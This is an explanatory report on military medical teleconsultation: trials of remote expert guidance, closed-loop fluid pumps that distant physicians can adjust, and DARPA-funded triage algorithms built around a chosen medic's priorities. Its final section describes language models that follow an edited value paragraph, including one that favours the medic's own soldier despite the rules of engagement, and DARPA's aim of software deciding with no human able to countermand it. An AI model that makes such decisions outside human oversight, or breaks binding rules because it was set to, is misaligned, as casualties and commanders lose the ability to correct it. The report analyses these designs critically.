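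McLeroy and colleagues calculated that downgraded and avoided evacuations saved an average of $87,261 each and about $2 million in total, compared with $909,973 to run the programme for three years. Dividing the total by the average gives 23 evacuations, or about one for every seven calls. The savings exclude requests for faster transport, because those cost money. The researchers think these requests probably made patients safer. They do not report how often downgraded patients later got worse, which would show whether the advice to downgrade was right.

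Callers have also chosen to ask for advice, usually because they are unsure, so they tend to be open to changing their plans. A medic who is certain that the pump should stop may be much less willing to listen. The consultant cannot carry out a new plan either, because ADVISOR does not arrange patient movement or handover and the commander controls the vehicles.

### A simulated patient with a remote expert

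The best evidence that military teleconsultation improves treatment comes from a simulation, which Pamplin, Veazey and colleagues reported in May 2024 in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Telementoring during Resource-Limited Patient Care Simulation*. At two centres, clinicians with little experience of critical illness each managed a simulated patient in an imaginary remote clinic, with one non-medical assistant. The patient had pneumonia that developed into acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. Eleven participants had a remote expert and twelve did not.

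| Measure | With a remote expert (11) | Without (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected tasks and procedures completed | 91% | 42% |
| Quality measures met during procedures | 68% | 29% |
| Simulated patients who survived | 82% | 17% |
| Mean minutes to secure an advanced airway | 15.2 | 22.8 (difference could be chance) |
| Mean minutes to release trapped air from the chest with a needle | 0.7 | 0.6 (difference could be chance) |
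| Mean minutes to place a chest tube | 22.3 | 12.3 |

The gap in completed tasks is very large for such a small trial. The survival figures (nine of eleven patients and two of twelve) add less evidence than they appear to, because the designers wrote the rules that decide whether a simulated patient lives, and completing the expected tasks tends to keep the patient alive.

The supported group took ten minutes longer to place a chest tube, which drains air or fluid from around the lung. Listening to instructions takes time, and the supported participants may have worked more carefully, since they met more of the quality measures. The delay would matter more for a patient who was deteriorating quickly. Both groups were equally fast at the emergency version, which uses a needle.

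The trial's participants were not combat medics. *Telemedicine to Improve Human Performance During Prolonged Field Care* (Pamplin, Veazey and colleagues, 2018), an earlier progress report, explains that the researchers first recruited physician trainees who had taken a critical care course. They found too few, and admitted that such trainees were not typical of the people who would give prolonged care, so they planned to open the study to other trainees and to medics. An expert's advice might help a medic more than a physician trainee, because the medic has more to learn. It might also help the medic less, if the instructions required knowledge that a medic's sixteen-week course does not provide.

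The choice of patient matters too. The team considered a burn, a crush injury and a head injury, and spent more than 200 hours developing each of the burn and pneumonia scenarios. They started with pneumonia because it had the clearest set of tasks for a participant to complete. That made the trial easier to score but left little room for reasonable disagreement. The participants needed someone who knew what to do next, whereas the medic and the physician in the truck both know what the pump does but disagree about whether to set its target for the wound or for the brain.

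The trial therefore supports giving inexperienced caregivers access to an expert, but it did not test what happens when a caregiver rejects the advice. The two groups had similar workload and stress. They also reported a similar sense of personal ownership of their patient, which suggests that people can take a great deal of remote advice without feeling that somebody else has taken over.

### Medics operating under a surgeon's guidance

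Two Dutch studies recruited combat medics to perform fasciotomies on embalmed human legs. A fasciotomy treats a swollen lower leg by cutting open the tight sheaths around the muscles. These sheaths divide the lower leg into four compartments, and the patient can lose the leg if one is left closed. The medics wore a headset with a camera and a small display, so that a specialist in another room could watch and talk them through the operation.

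*Telemedicine-Guided Two-Incision Lower Leg Fasciotomy Performed by Combat Medics* (Stark, Borger van der Burg and colleagues, 2023) reports a first trial of remote guidance with nine medics. Three were guided through one model of headset, three through another, and three had no guidance. All three groups had a median overall performance score of 3 out of 5, which counted as competent. The guided medics scored better on one item, adapting to differences in anatomy (3 against 1). They also finished two to three and a half minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. All nine had just attended a lecture on the operation, which Stark and colleagues think may explain why the unguided medics did so well.

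The later randomized trial, *Telemedicine Improves Performance of a Two-Incision Lower Leg Fasciotomy by Combat Medics*, was larger, with 18 guided and 18 unguided medics from NATO special operations forces, none of whom had done the operation before. The typical guided medic fully opened all four compartments, while the typical unguided medic only partly opened two of them, at the front of the leg and deep in the calf. The difference was not statistically significant for the other two compartments. Overall performance was 3 out of 5 with guidance and 1 without.

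Two guided medics and eleven unguided ones damaged muscle. Three unguided medics and no guided ones damaged a vein. The researchers report the vein difference as highly significant, but Fisher's exact test, which they name, gives a p-value of about 0.23 for those numbers, so the difference could well be due to chance. Nobody damaged a nerve or an artery. The guided medics were much slower this time, averaging nearly 20 minutes against just under 11, but the unguided medics' speed was no advantage because they often left compartments partly closed.

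The trial has weaknesses beyond its artificial setting. The researchers calculated that they needed 106 participants but could find only 36. The specialists who supervised the operations also judged the results, knowing which medics had received guidance, and may have scored their own pupils generously. The wireless connection in the building was stable throughout, which a medic in the field could not count on.

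The remote adviser in these studies may also be a supervisor. The trial's researchers write that legislation does not currently allow combat medics to perform such surgery, and that a remote specialist might provide the supervision the law requires. If so, the medic could not lawfully operate without the remote surgeon, much as the remote physician's order made the morphine legal in Aachen in 2012. A medic who lost the connection halfway through the leg surgery would then lose both the guidance and the legal permission to continue.

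### How much the physician needs to see

Live video is probably unnecessary for most consultations. *Point of View Telemedicine at Point of Care* (Weymouth, Thaut and Olson, 2018) compared radio alone with radio plus video from a helmet camera. Medics, medical students and junior doctors treated two simulated casualties, one bleeding from a limb and one with a collapsed lung, while more senior doctors advised them. The people treating the casualties always wore the camera and did not know whether it was transmitting.

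Video made no significant difference to the number of treatments, the time taken or anyone's confidence. With video, 18 patients were evacuated within the ten-minute limit, compared with 14 without it, a difference the researchers treat only as a trend. The study had 25 participants, too few to detect a modest benefit. The injuries were obvious, and the people treating them had all taken a combat casualty course within the previous two years, so they may not have needed much advice, with or without video.

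Robbins and colleagues also consider voice sufficient for most consultations, ideally with photographs. They reserve video mainly for guiding a procedure, where early results from one small study suggested that quality may suffer with voice alone. Video is also the most likely to fail. While preparing their simulation, Pamplin and colleagues found that ordinary video-calling apps dropped the picture even on good connections. Restarting the call fixed the problem more than 90% of the time, and when it didn't, they went back to voice. One augmented-reality headset did not work over a mobile network.

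A dispute about a pump falls between an ordinary consultation and a guided operation. The physician does not need to watch the medic's hands, but does need to know whether the line is still in the vein and how fast the dressing is soaking through. A few good photographs taken five minutes apart might show both better than a jerky video.

### What nobody has reported

Robbins and colleagues state that nobody has reported an adverse outcome associated with military teleconsultation. This is encouraging, but adverse outcomes may have gone unreported. The people who run the service collect casualty outcomes "when available" and track the percentage of forms that caregivers and specialists complete, so they evidently do not expect to receive every form.

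The wider reporting system also has gaps. According to GAO, staff can enter a safety event only for locations where the military's reporting software has been set up, and each service must request setup for its own operational sites. Staff who cannot access the software are supposed to keep a paper record and enter it within 72 hours, which GAO notes may be impractical in some settings. GAO analysed the reports from operational settings for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 but omitted the results because the Department of Defense considered them sensitive. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many events involved remote advice.

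Harm from bad advice is also hard to recognise. A casualty with a severe head injury may die whatever anyone does, and a medic who followed a poor recommendation may never learn that it was poor. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that badly communicated information leads to long consultations and delayed care. Delay can itself be an adverse outcome for a bleeding patient, but a safety database is unlikely to list it under teleconsultation.

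### Overruling a pump from a distance

Robbins and colleagues say the hardest and most dangerous part of teleconsultation is giving accurate advice about a casualty whom the specialist cannot assess. Inaccurate information can lead to bad recommendations and, at worst, bad outcomes, but more often it leads to confusion. They place much of the burden on the caregiver, who must examine the patient well and describe the findings efficiently, often while worrying that the specialist will judge him.

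Suppose the medic in the truck reports that the casualty is drowsy with a blood pressure of 84, but forgets to mention the wet dressing. The physician recommends a higher pressure target to protect the injured brain. The pump gives more fluid, and the wound bleeds faster. The physician's reasoning was sound for the patient described, and the pump worked as instructed.

The reading of 84 could be wrong too. If the sensor has slipped, a medic who reads the number aloud and a data link that sends it directly to the physician both pass on the error. The physician may take the matching figures as confirmation, although both come from one faulty measurement. A separate cuff pressure or a check of the pulse at the wrist would be more useful than repeating the number on the screen.

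A physician who wants to overrule the device therefore has to ask about the device as well as the patient. The physician needs to know what the device measures, how its sensor is attached, which target it is using, how much fluid it has given, and whether "stop" will end the infusion or only hold the last rate. The VC3 script already has a section for equipment, so a unit could add these questions there. But a medic who sees an immediate danger should not have to answer them before pressing "stop".

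The remote physician's judgement is sometimes better than the medic's. A physician who hears that the casualty has become harder to wake may recognise rising pressure in the skull while the medic is still concentrating on the wound. That is a good reason for the medic to listen, and for the physician to explain the concern instead of just giving a new number, so that the medic can look for signs that would show whether the concern is justified.

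The guideline's rule about responsibility works reasonably well when the physician can only give advice, because the medic has to carry out any change and can refuse. It works poorly if the physician can adjust the pump directly, a possibility that Army researchers studied in 2026. The medic would then be responsible for the safety of a change that the physician made, perhaps without the medic noticing.

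None of the US guidance on military teleconsultation, Ranger medical practice or closed-loop devices sets a rule for disagreements with an algorithm. Robbins and colleagues mention artificial intelligence once, when they suggest that recordings of today's consultations could help developers build decision support that works without a network. They do not discuss what a caregiver should do if that software and a physician give different advice. The rule that the caregiver is responsible would suggest that the medic has the last word, but it was written for advice from people on the phone. A unit that wanted to apply it to a pump would have to add that to its own written procedures.

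## Closed-loop fluid devices and a physician who can adjust them

A physician who advises by phone has to rely on the medic to change the pump's settings. Engineers have built prototype systems that let a physician in another city change them directly while the medic keeps pressure on the wound. Whether the physician should be able to do this without the medic's agreement depends partly on how the pump responds to a new target.

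### From a pressure reading to a flow of fluid

A closed-loop fluid device repeats a short cycle. A cuff or other sensor measures the casualty's blood pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A program called the controller subtracts this reading from the target pressure to calculate the error. A control rule converts the error into a flow rate, and the pump delivers fluid at that rate.

The simplest control rule is proportional:

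flow rate = gain × (target pressure − measured pressure)

The designers choose the gain. With a gain of 2 mL per minute for each mmHg of error, a casualty 10 mmHg below the target pressure receives 20 mL a minute, and a casualty at the target receives nothing. This rule leaves the pressure below the target when the casualty is still bleeding. If he loses 20 mL a minute and his pressure holds steady only while the pump replaces all of it, the pressure will settle 10 mmHg below the target, because the pump delivers 20 mL a minute only at that error.

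A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, like the one US Army researchers tested in *Evaluation of a Proportional–Integral–Derivative Controller for Hemorrhage Resuscitation*, adds two terms to the rule. The integral term grows for as long as the error lasts, which removes the shortfall, and the derivative term responds to how quickly the error is changing. If a medic who disagrees with the program stops the flow for five minutes and the program keeps adding up the error, the pump may restart much faster than the casualty's pressure warrants. Designers can freeze or reset the sum during a stop, but whoever restarts the pump needs to know whether they did.

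Other controllers estimate how the individual patient responds. In *In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller*, Snider, Vega and colleagues (2024) tested a controller in pigs. It tracks how the pressure responds to added volume and adjusts its flow to reach a target mean arterial pressure. Mean pressure is the average over a heartbeat, so it is lower than systolic pressure, which is the peak. If a physician asks for "80" while thinking of mean pressure but the pump works from systolic pressure, the patient will get far less fluid than intended.

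The device also needs limits on flow, total volume and permitted targets, and alarms for a lost signal, a blocked line or a pressure that fails to rise. *In Vivo Evaluation of Two Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers*, an Army study, allowed up to two units of whole blood, supplemented by a salt solution. Within that limit, both controllers reached their target and held it for at least an hour with only intermittent pressure readings. RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance* reports that the draft pointed manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop controllers, for design rules.

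Somebody has to take over when the device reaches a limit. Goldman (2023), in *Remote Control of Medical Devices*, proposes a scale of medical automation from 0 to 5, adapted from the one for self-driving cars. In one level-4 example, a device adjusts a burn patient's fluid and painkillers according to urine output. If it cannot reach its target, or the fluid exceeds a preset limit, it notifies the caregiver and control "may revert to the caregiver". The medic would therefore get the pump back just when the usual treatment had failed. If a remote physician can also adjust the device, "the caregiver" could mean either person, and each might assume the other had taken over.

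### How well controllers hold a target

In animals, controllers can hold a blood pressure target about as well as a physician. *Performance of closed-loop resuscitation of haemorrhagic shock* compared a physician with two algorithms that gave fluid to rats after blood loss. The physician kept the pressure between 80 and 90 mmHg for 76.8% of the time, and the algorithms did so for 64.6% and 80.9%, which the researchers considered similar. A physician in a laboratory can watch one rat continuously, but a medic with a second casualty may not check the pressure for minutes at a time. The controller's main advantage in the truck would therefore be that it monitors the pressure constantly.

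Researchers have also begun testing controllers during transport. *Autonomous precision resuscitation during ground and air transport* (2024) describes a system that gave pigs with severe liver injuries fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the vessels. The researchers tested whether it could stabilise the pigs for up to three hours, including while they were being moved by road and air.

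A closed-loop system can produce the same blood pressure as a physician while treating the patient differently. *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system* compared 20 anaesthesiologists managing simulated bleeding with a closed-loop system working alone or alongside a practitioner. The system began treatment earlier, gave more fluid and kept the heart's output higher, yet mean pressure was no different. A remote physician who follows only the pressure would not see how much fluid the system had used, which may matter more to a medic with one bag left.

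Some evidence also suggests that a person can stay in the loop without making treatment less efficient. *Closed-loop- and decision-assist-guided fluid therapy of human hemorrhage* compared three ways of treating blood loss in people: fixed doses from a formula, software that recommended a dose for someone to give, and a fully closed loop. Both computer-guided methods reached the treatment goal more efficiently than the formula and diluted the blood less. If these results hold in the field, an army could require a medic to approve each change without losing much of the benefit, as long as the medic is free to respond.

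All of these experiments measured how well somebody reached a goal the researchers had chosen. The medic and the physician in the truck disagree about the goal itself, and a controller that holds blood pressure perfectly at 110 mmHg still does harm if the right target was 90.

### How often clinicians depart from fluid advice

Burn care offers some of the best records of how clinicians respond to a computer's advice about fluid. People with large burns need enough fluid to prevent shock, but too much can cause dangerous swelling. The Burn Navigator, a commercial advisory system based on US Army software, recommends a new infusion rate every hour.

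*Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* explains how the program calculates a fluid rate. One formula predicts the next hour's urine output from the patient's details, the burn and the previous three hours of output. Another predicts how output will respond to a change in fluid. The program then applies some practical rules and recommends a rate intended to keep urine output between 30 and 50 mL an hour. Researchers also built a closed-loop version for animal tests, in which an automatic urine meter controlled the pump, but nobody has commercialised it.

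The US military's burn guideline, the Joint Trauma System's *Burn Care* (2016), leaves the clinician in charge. Its order form tells staff to follow the Navigator's prompts if they have one, but to "use clinical judgment" when interpreting its recommendations. The civilian *American Burn Association Clinical Practice Guidelines on Burn Shock Resuscitation* (Cartotto, 2023) make only a weak recommendation that clinicians consider such software.

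*Initial Results of the American Burn Association (ABA) Observational Multi-Center Evaluation* defines following the advice as keeping the hourly fluid rate within 20 mL of the recommendation at least 83% of the time. Over a full day, a clinician could depart from the advice for four hours and still count as having followed it.

The 20 mL margin is stricter for patients on high infusion rates than for those on low ones. Under the military order form, an adult weighing 40 to 80 kg starts at 10 mL an hour for each percent of skin burned, so a patient with 34% burns would start at 340 mL an hour. A difference of 20 mL is about 6% of that rate, but 20% if the rate later falls to 100 mL an hour.

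Patients whose clinicians followed the Navigator had significantly less burn shock. Overriding the software may have contributed to shock, or shock may have led clinicians to override the software. A clinician who sees a patient sliding into shock may give more fluid than the software recommends, which places that patient in the group whose clinicians did not follow the advice. The comparison also does not show why a clinician departed from the advice in a particular hour, or whether the patient was better off for it.

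The amounts of fluid varied widely even with the same software. Rizzo, Coates and colleagues (2022), in *The Battle of the Titans*, analysed 285 patients at five American burn centres that used the Navigator:

| Measure over the first 24 hours | Result |
|---|---|
| Median main fluid, per kg of body weight and percent of skin burned | 3.7 mL |
| Range of main fluid on the same measure | 1.3 to 12.3 mL |
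| Range of all fluids on the same measure | 1.7 to 15.3 mL |

An 80 kg adult with burns over 34% of the skin would receive between about 3.5 and 33 litres of the main fluid across this range. Rizzo and colleagues conclude that the Navigator appeared to standardise treatment across the centres, and most of the differences between pairs of centres were no longer significant after statistical correction. The software is designed to give different advice to patients who respond differently, so the spread between patients does not measure how far clinicians departed from its advice.

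Counting overrides also requires reliable records. Coates, Rizzo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nursing Documentation Variability Among Burn Centers Using the Burn Navigator* that the Navigator does not send its data to the hospital's electronic record, so nurses must document the same treatment twice. A typing mistake in one system could look like a decision to ignore the Navigator's advice.

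*Burn Resuscitation* describes a review by Cancio and colleagues, who found that clinicians were significantly less likely to reduce fluid when urine output was high than to increase it when output was low. An algorithm that requires reductions could correct this bias. But burn centres have plenty of fluid, while a medic with half a litre left has good reason to err towards giving too little. A unit should therefore not assume that its medics will override a pump in the way burn doctors override the Navigator.

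### Putting the controls in a distant physician's hands

With the Burn Navigator, one clinical team receives the advice and sets the pump. Remote control lets a second person change the settings. *Remote control of Medical Devices*, Julian Goldman's slides from a September 2023 conference, describes several demonstrations with simulated patients. In one from December 2021, an ambulance technician in Toronto asked for help with a patient whose oxygen level was low. A physician in Seattle turned the ventilator's oxygen up to the maximum, which did not help, then raised the pressure that the ventilator holds in the lungs between breaths. The patient's oxygen level rose.

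In another demonstration, a remote physician raised the same ventilator pressure for a patient in Cambridge, Massachusetts. When the patient's blood pressure then fell, the physician increased an infusion of norepinephrine, a vasopressor. A later exercise at Fort Detrick, Maryland, simulated evacuation by unmanned aircraft. The medic reported low blood pressure, and a physician in Washington state reduced both the sedative and the ventilator pressure.

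In all of these scenarios, somebody at the bedside wanted help and did not object to the physician's changes. In the slides, "competition for device control" is a separate risk, which the team demonstrated with a live infusion pump. Some of the equipment was not yet ready for clinical use, and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, was still drafting a standard for remote control.

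AAMI had already published interim advice during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals wanted to adjust ventilators without sending staff into infected patients' rooms. That advice, *Emergency Use Guidance for Remote Control of Medical Devices* (2020), is written for trained health workers operating the devices in hospitals or in buildings converted for patients, so it does not cover a medic and a rifleman in a truck. The patient-safety organisation ECRI listed remote operation among the ten leading health technology hazards for 2021 in *Remote Operation of Medical Devices Designed for Bedside Use Introduces Insidious Risks* (2021).

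Delay is a hazard. *Towards Safe Medical Device Remote Control in Tele-Critical Care Applications* (2022) tested a commercial infusion pump by connecting it to a research platform and changing its flow from beside the patient and over the internet. The pump took three to eight seconds to carry out each change. The paper calls this delay generally acceptable, and it probably is for a single physician with a stable patient. But when two people are issuing commands, eight seconds is long enough for a command the physician sent before the medic pressed "stop" to arrive afterward.

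Zhang, Forti and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Testing of a Ventilator Remote Control System*, found that a remotely controlled ventilator needs a connection of at least 12 megabits per second, with a delay of no more than half a second and no more than 1% of data lost. On worse connections, commands arrived late, the ventilator's waveforms froze or fell out of sync on the physician's screen, or the link failed. A satellite phone like the one in the truck carries far less data. A pump would need less than a ventilator with live waveforms, but a physician should still be able to see how old the displayed pressure is.

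The ventilator ignored commands outside its permitted range. Such a limit protects the patient from a dose ten times too large, but it would accept a pressure target of 110 as readily as one of 100. In a separate usability test, 15 respiratory therapists completed all 285 assigned tasks on a ventilator across the country without a dangerous error. They worked from an office, and nobody at the other end was trying to set the ventilator differently.

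A new pressure target may also affect more than one machine. Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, bench-tested ten controllers that automate vasopressors for bleeding patients whose pressure no longer responds to fluid. If a fluid pump and a vasopressor pump both aim at the same target, a physician who raises it could increase both the fluid and the drug. Snider, Vega and colleagues (2022), in *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems*, warn that automated systems treating the same patient could compete with each other, and argue for a supervisory controller to coordinate them. Somebody would still have to choose the target for such a controller.

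### The Army's study with combat medics

US Army researchers planned a study for summer 2026 in which nine combat medics at Fort Rucker, Alabama, would each treat a simulated casualty in a confined space that imitates an evacuation vehicle. Each medic would complete three 30-minute runs in random order. The researchers want to compare conventional unsupported care with closed-loop control and with telemedicine that includes remote management of the device, so these are presumably the three arms.

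The researchers measure how many medical tasks each medic completes and how long they take. They also record how quickly the casualty reaches a systolic pressure of 100 mmHg and how far the pressure deviates from that value. Afterwards, medics fill in a survey about the technology, a workload questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index and a questionnaire about trust in automation.

The full report was due in autumn 2026, and no results had appeared by early October. A trial run in February, with a medic from the study team, tested the procedures and produced no research data. The researchers expect medics to like the technology, work faster and feel less burdened. They base this on earlier research with clinicians, whose training and daily work differ a good deal from a medic's.

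Comparing each medic's performance with and without the pump removes much of the variation in skill, which helps when there are only nine participants. The difference must still be consistent across medics to be convincing. Even if seven of the nine completed more tasks with the pump, that count alone could not rule out chance.

The separate parts of the workload score may be more informative than the total. In *Evaluating Telemedical Supervision for Critical Anesthesia Scenarios*, trainee anaesthetists managed a simulated emergency with a senior doctor either on a video link or available in person. The remotely supervised group rated mental demand lower (67.9 out of 100, against 77.8) but time pressure higher (64.3 against 55.6). Only 16 trainees took part, so neither difference is reliable. Both are plausible, because a remote physician can take over some of the thinking but also give the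 medic another person to answer while treating a bleeding casualty.

The fixed target also limits what the Army study can show about authority. A medic scores well by keeping the pressure near 100, whether or not 100 suits the casualty. Unless the remote physician's script includes an order the medic has reason to dispute, the study will show only whether remote control helps when the medic and physician agree.

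### A worked example with one bag of fluid

The following numbers are invented. The casualty's systolic pressure stays at 78 mmHg and the pump's target is 100. The pump uses the proportional rule with a gain of 2 mL per minute for each mmHg of error, so it delivers 2 × (100 − 78) = 44 mL per minute. The medic has 500 mL of fluid left, and a second casualty is waiting. The physician suspects a head injury and raises the target to 110. The medic, worried about the bleeding, would have preferred 90.

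| Target (mmHg) | Error (mmHg) | Flow (mL per minute) | Time until 500 mL runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 12 | 24 | 20.8 minutes |
| 100 | 22 | 44 | 11.4 minutes |
| 110 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 minutes |

Raising the target by 10% has increased the flow by 45%. The proportional increase is larger when the casualty's pressure is closer to the original target. At a measured pressure of 98, the same change would increase the flow from 4 to 24 mL a minute. A physician who thinks in pressures may not realise how quickly a small adjustment can empty the bag, so before the physician confirms the change, the remote screen should show the new flow and how long the bag will last.

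A pressure that stays at 78 while fluid is going in is a warning. The casualty may be losing blood as fast as the pump replaces it, or the sensor may have slipped. In either case, raising the target empties the bag sooner without correcting the cause.

A separate limit on volume would settle part of the dispute. If the medic reserves 250 mL for the second casualty, the pump stops after 5.7 minutes at the old target or 3.9 minutes at the new one. The physician can still influence how fast the first casualty receives his share, but cannot give him the fluid reserved for the second. Whether the medic alone may divide the fluid is partly the commander's decision.

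### Whose command the pump should obey

Suppose the physician's new target takes effect and the medic presses "stop" two minutes later. The pump has delivered 128 mL at the higher rate, and 372 mL remain.

If the pump follows the latest command, it stops, but the physician can restart it. A remote physician may mistake the stop for a fault. If the physician resends the target of 110 one minute later, the bag will be empty in another 5.8 minutes unless the medic notices. The medic and physician could keep reversing each other's commands without speaking. A delayed command could also restart the pump without the physician meaning to overrule anyone. *Towards Safe Medical Device Remote Control in Tele-Critical Care Applications* warns of unexpected behaviour when a device has no explicit order of priority, and a pump without one could easily end up following whichever command came last.

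The same abstract gives "always prioritize local control over far control" as an example of a better rule. Under that rule, the medic's "stop" would hold, and the 372 mL would remain available for the second casualty. But the person at the pump can be wrong, and the physician can then only argue. The rule also gives priority to anyone who can reach the button. If the medic is unconscious and a frightened rifleman has switched the pump off, the physician, who is the only person on the link with medical training, cannot turn it back on.

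A unit might instead let the physician set the target while the medic keeps the right to stop the pump at any time. This respects the physician's expertise and gives the medic a safeguard against immediate danger. But a medic who wants a target of 90 can choose only between 64 mL a minute and nothing. The medic could run the pump for three minutes in every eight, which averages 24 mL a minute, the same flow that a target of 90 would have produced. But the casualty would get surges of fluid, and the medic would be doing the pump's work by hand. The unit could avoid this by letting the medic lower the target within limits set in advance by the medical director, much as remote intensive care units agree on tiers of authority.

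Requiring the medic and the physician to agree before a restart prevents either from undoing a stop without the other's knowledge. It also makes an accidental stop hard to reverse. If the medic leaves to treat the second casualty and the physician cannot get an answer for five minutes, the first casualty misses 220 mL at the old target or 320 mL at the new one. That could help or harm him, depending on which injury matters more. The nearest existing practice is on some hospital infusion pumps. AAMI reports that staff can manage these remotely, with limited control of the settings and "with manual confirmation". If the person confirming is at the bedside, two people must agree to every remote change, which is stricter than requiring agreement only for restarts.

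The case for local priority is strongest for stopping the pump, because the medic is beside the casualty and doesn't need a network to give the command. It is weaker for choosing the target, where the physician's expertise matters more. For the truck, it would be reasonable to let the medic stop the pump immediately and to show the physician's new target on the pump's screen as a request that takes effect when the medic accepts it. An alarm a few minutes after any stop would remind the medic that the casualty is getting no fluid. The unit would need a separate rule for when the medic cannot respond.

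The medic and the physician also need to know who has control. *Towards Safe Medical Device Remote Control in Tele-Critical Care Applications* calls for a clear indication of this and an order of priority. The physician's display should distinguish "stopped by medic" from "stopped by fault" so that the physician knows whether to ask the medic why or get the pump running again.

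## Triage algorithms built to decide as a chosen medic would

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded triage programs that choose which casualty to treat first according to how much a particular medic values, for example, saving the most lives or looking after his own unit. Through this research, called In the Moment, DARPA wants to learn whether people delegate decisions more readily to software designed to follow their priorities.

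The programme concentrates on choices about which competent people disagree. Suppose a bomber and one of his victims both need the only medic, and the bomber is bleeding faster. Some medics would treat the bomber because he is closer to death, others would treat the victim, and no later test can show which choice was right. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that triage choices like this have no single gold standard, and that even experts may not agree on a consistent set of preferences.

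Turek (2024), who managed the programme for DARPA, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* that DARPA wants algorithms that "can assume human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities", with combat triage as one example. "Off the loop" means that the software decides without human oversight. Nobody could then countermand an individual triage decision, and the last human decision would be whose priorities to load into the algorithm.

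### Measuring a medic's priorities

HSToday lists two teams that measure people's decision-making, Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology, and two that build the algorithms, Kitware and Parallax. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) explains Soar Technology's method. Participants take psychological tests and then work through short triage dilemmas, each written to bring out one attribute, meaning a stable tendency in how someone decides. One attribute is the weight a medic gives to the total number of survivors. A medic who scores high may treat several moderately wounded soldiers before one who is close to death, while a low scorer may treat the dying soldier first.

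The researchers record each attribute as a spread of values, because the same medic can answer similar dilemmas differently. They then calculate how closely an algorithm's choices match that spread.

Cohn and colleagues estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 dilemmas for each person in each scenario. They used fewer and smoothed the results statistically. Smoothing can't replace the missing answers, so a profile based on a short test may be wrong about the medic's priorities. A unit would need to decide whether medics may correct profiles they disagree with.

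### Turning a profile into a choice

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios to test six attributes:

| Attribute | What a high setting favours | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Keeping to the rule, even when an exception might save time or effort | 3 |
| Fairness | Treating people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
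| Risk aversion | The option with the narrower range of outcomes, even if it is worse on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Staying with the current patient instead of switching to a new one | 12 |
| Moral desert | Patients who acted well, such as someone hurt while helping others | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Saving the most people, even if that means withholding care from some | 21 |

The decisions come from a large language model, a program trained on text to generate written answers. Hu and colleagues set an attribute by adding a paragraph to the model's instructions. For fairness, the paragraph defines the term and describes how a very fair or very unfair person behaves. The model needs no retraining, so anyone who can edit the paragraph can change the model's priorities.

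Because the model can answer the same question differently each time, Hu and colleagues also tried a form of voting. To get a fair decision, they asked the model five times with the high-fairness paragraph and five times with the low-fairness one, then subtracted each option's low-fairness votes from its high-fairness votes. If casualty A gets four votes under high fairness and two under low fairness, A scores 2. Casualty B, with one and three, scores −2, so the program chooses A. It then displays one explanation, picked at random from those that supported the winning answer. A physician deciding whether to object therefore sees only one of several possible arguments.

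*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Kitware method in which a language model rates every option from 0 to 100 on an attribute. The program then selects the option whose rating is closest to the target.

In one example, a medic has two patients, a soldier from the medic's own unit with serious internal injuries and an enemy fighter with a severe thigh wound. The rules of engagement in the scenario require neutral treatment of American and non-American casualties. Without a target, the model selects the enemy fighter for treatment and gives the rules as the reason. With a target of 90 for favouring one's own group, the model rates treating the soldier at 100 and treating the enemy at 0. The soldier's rating is 10 points from the target and the enemy's is 90 points away, so the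 program selects the soldier and gives his closer affiliation as the reason.

A doctor might defend that choice on medical grounds, but the program based it on a personal preference that the rules required the medic to set aside. The cut-off is also abrupt. With ratings of 100 and 0, the program selects the soldier at a target of 51 and the enemy at a target of 49, so a small error in measuring the medic could reverse the decision.

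### How closely the software followed its settings

The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Later researchers have used newer models and a larger set of questions:

| Study | Model | Questions | Average accuracy at the start | With the method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 2, 13B | 62 scenarios | 50% | 85% |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Llama 3.3, 70B | The same set | 49% | 74% |
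| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 200 revised examples | 55% | 79% |

"Accuracy" is the share of the model's answers whose label, high or low on the attribute, matches its setting. In the 2024 test, a model that ignores its setting averages 50%, because the same answer is right for one setting and wrong for the other. The researcher who wrote each scenario assigned the labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them. The scores therefore measure how well the model follows instructions about values, not whether more casualties would live.

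The rows are not directly comparable, because the methods differ as well as the models. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) used the instruction paragraph without the voting. Some results are also fragile because they rest on few scenarios. Protocol focus had only three, so one different answer changes a setting's score by 33 percentage points. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrote and expanded the questions because the original set was small and contained frequent errors.

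Chen and colleagues found that models followed high settings much more reliably than low ones. Their best result with GPT-4o was 90.5% for high settings and 68% for low. If a medical director had asked for less weight on moral desert, the software would have failed to apply that setting in about a third of cases. The company that trained the model thus has some influence over the triage order, although nobody in the unit chose it. Current models may follow low settings better, but a unit would have to test that before relying on it.

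The way researchers score a match can also hide disagreement. Adams and colleagues compare the target with the average rating of all the options the program selected. If a medic favours his own unit in five dilemmas out of ten, and the program does so only in the other five, both average 50 even though they never make the same choice.

### Whether medics delegate to software that agrees with them

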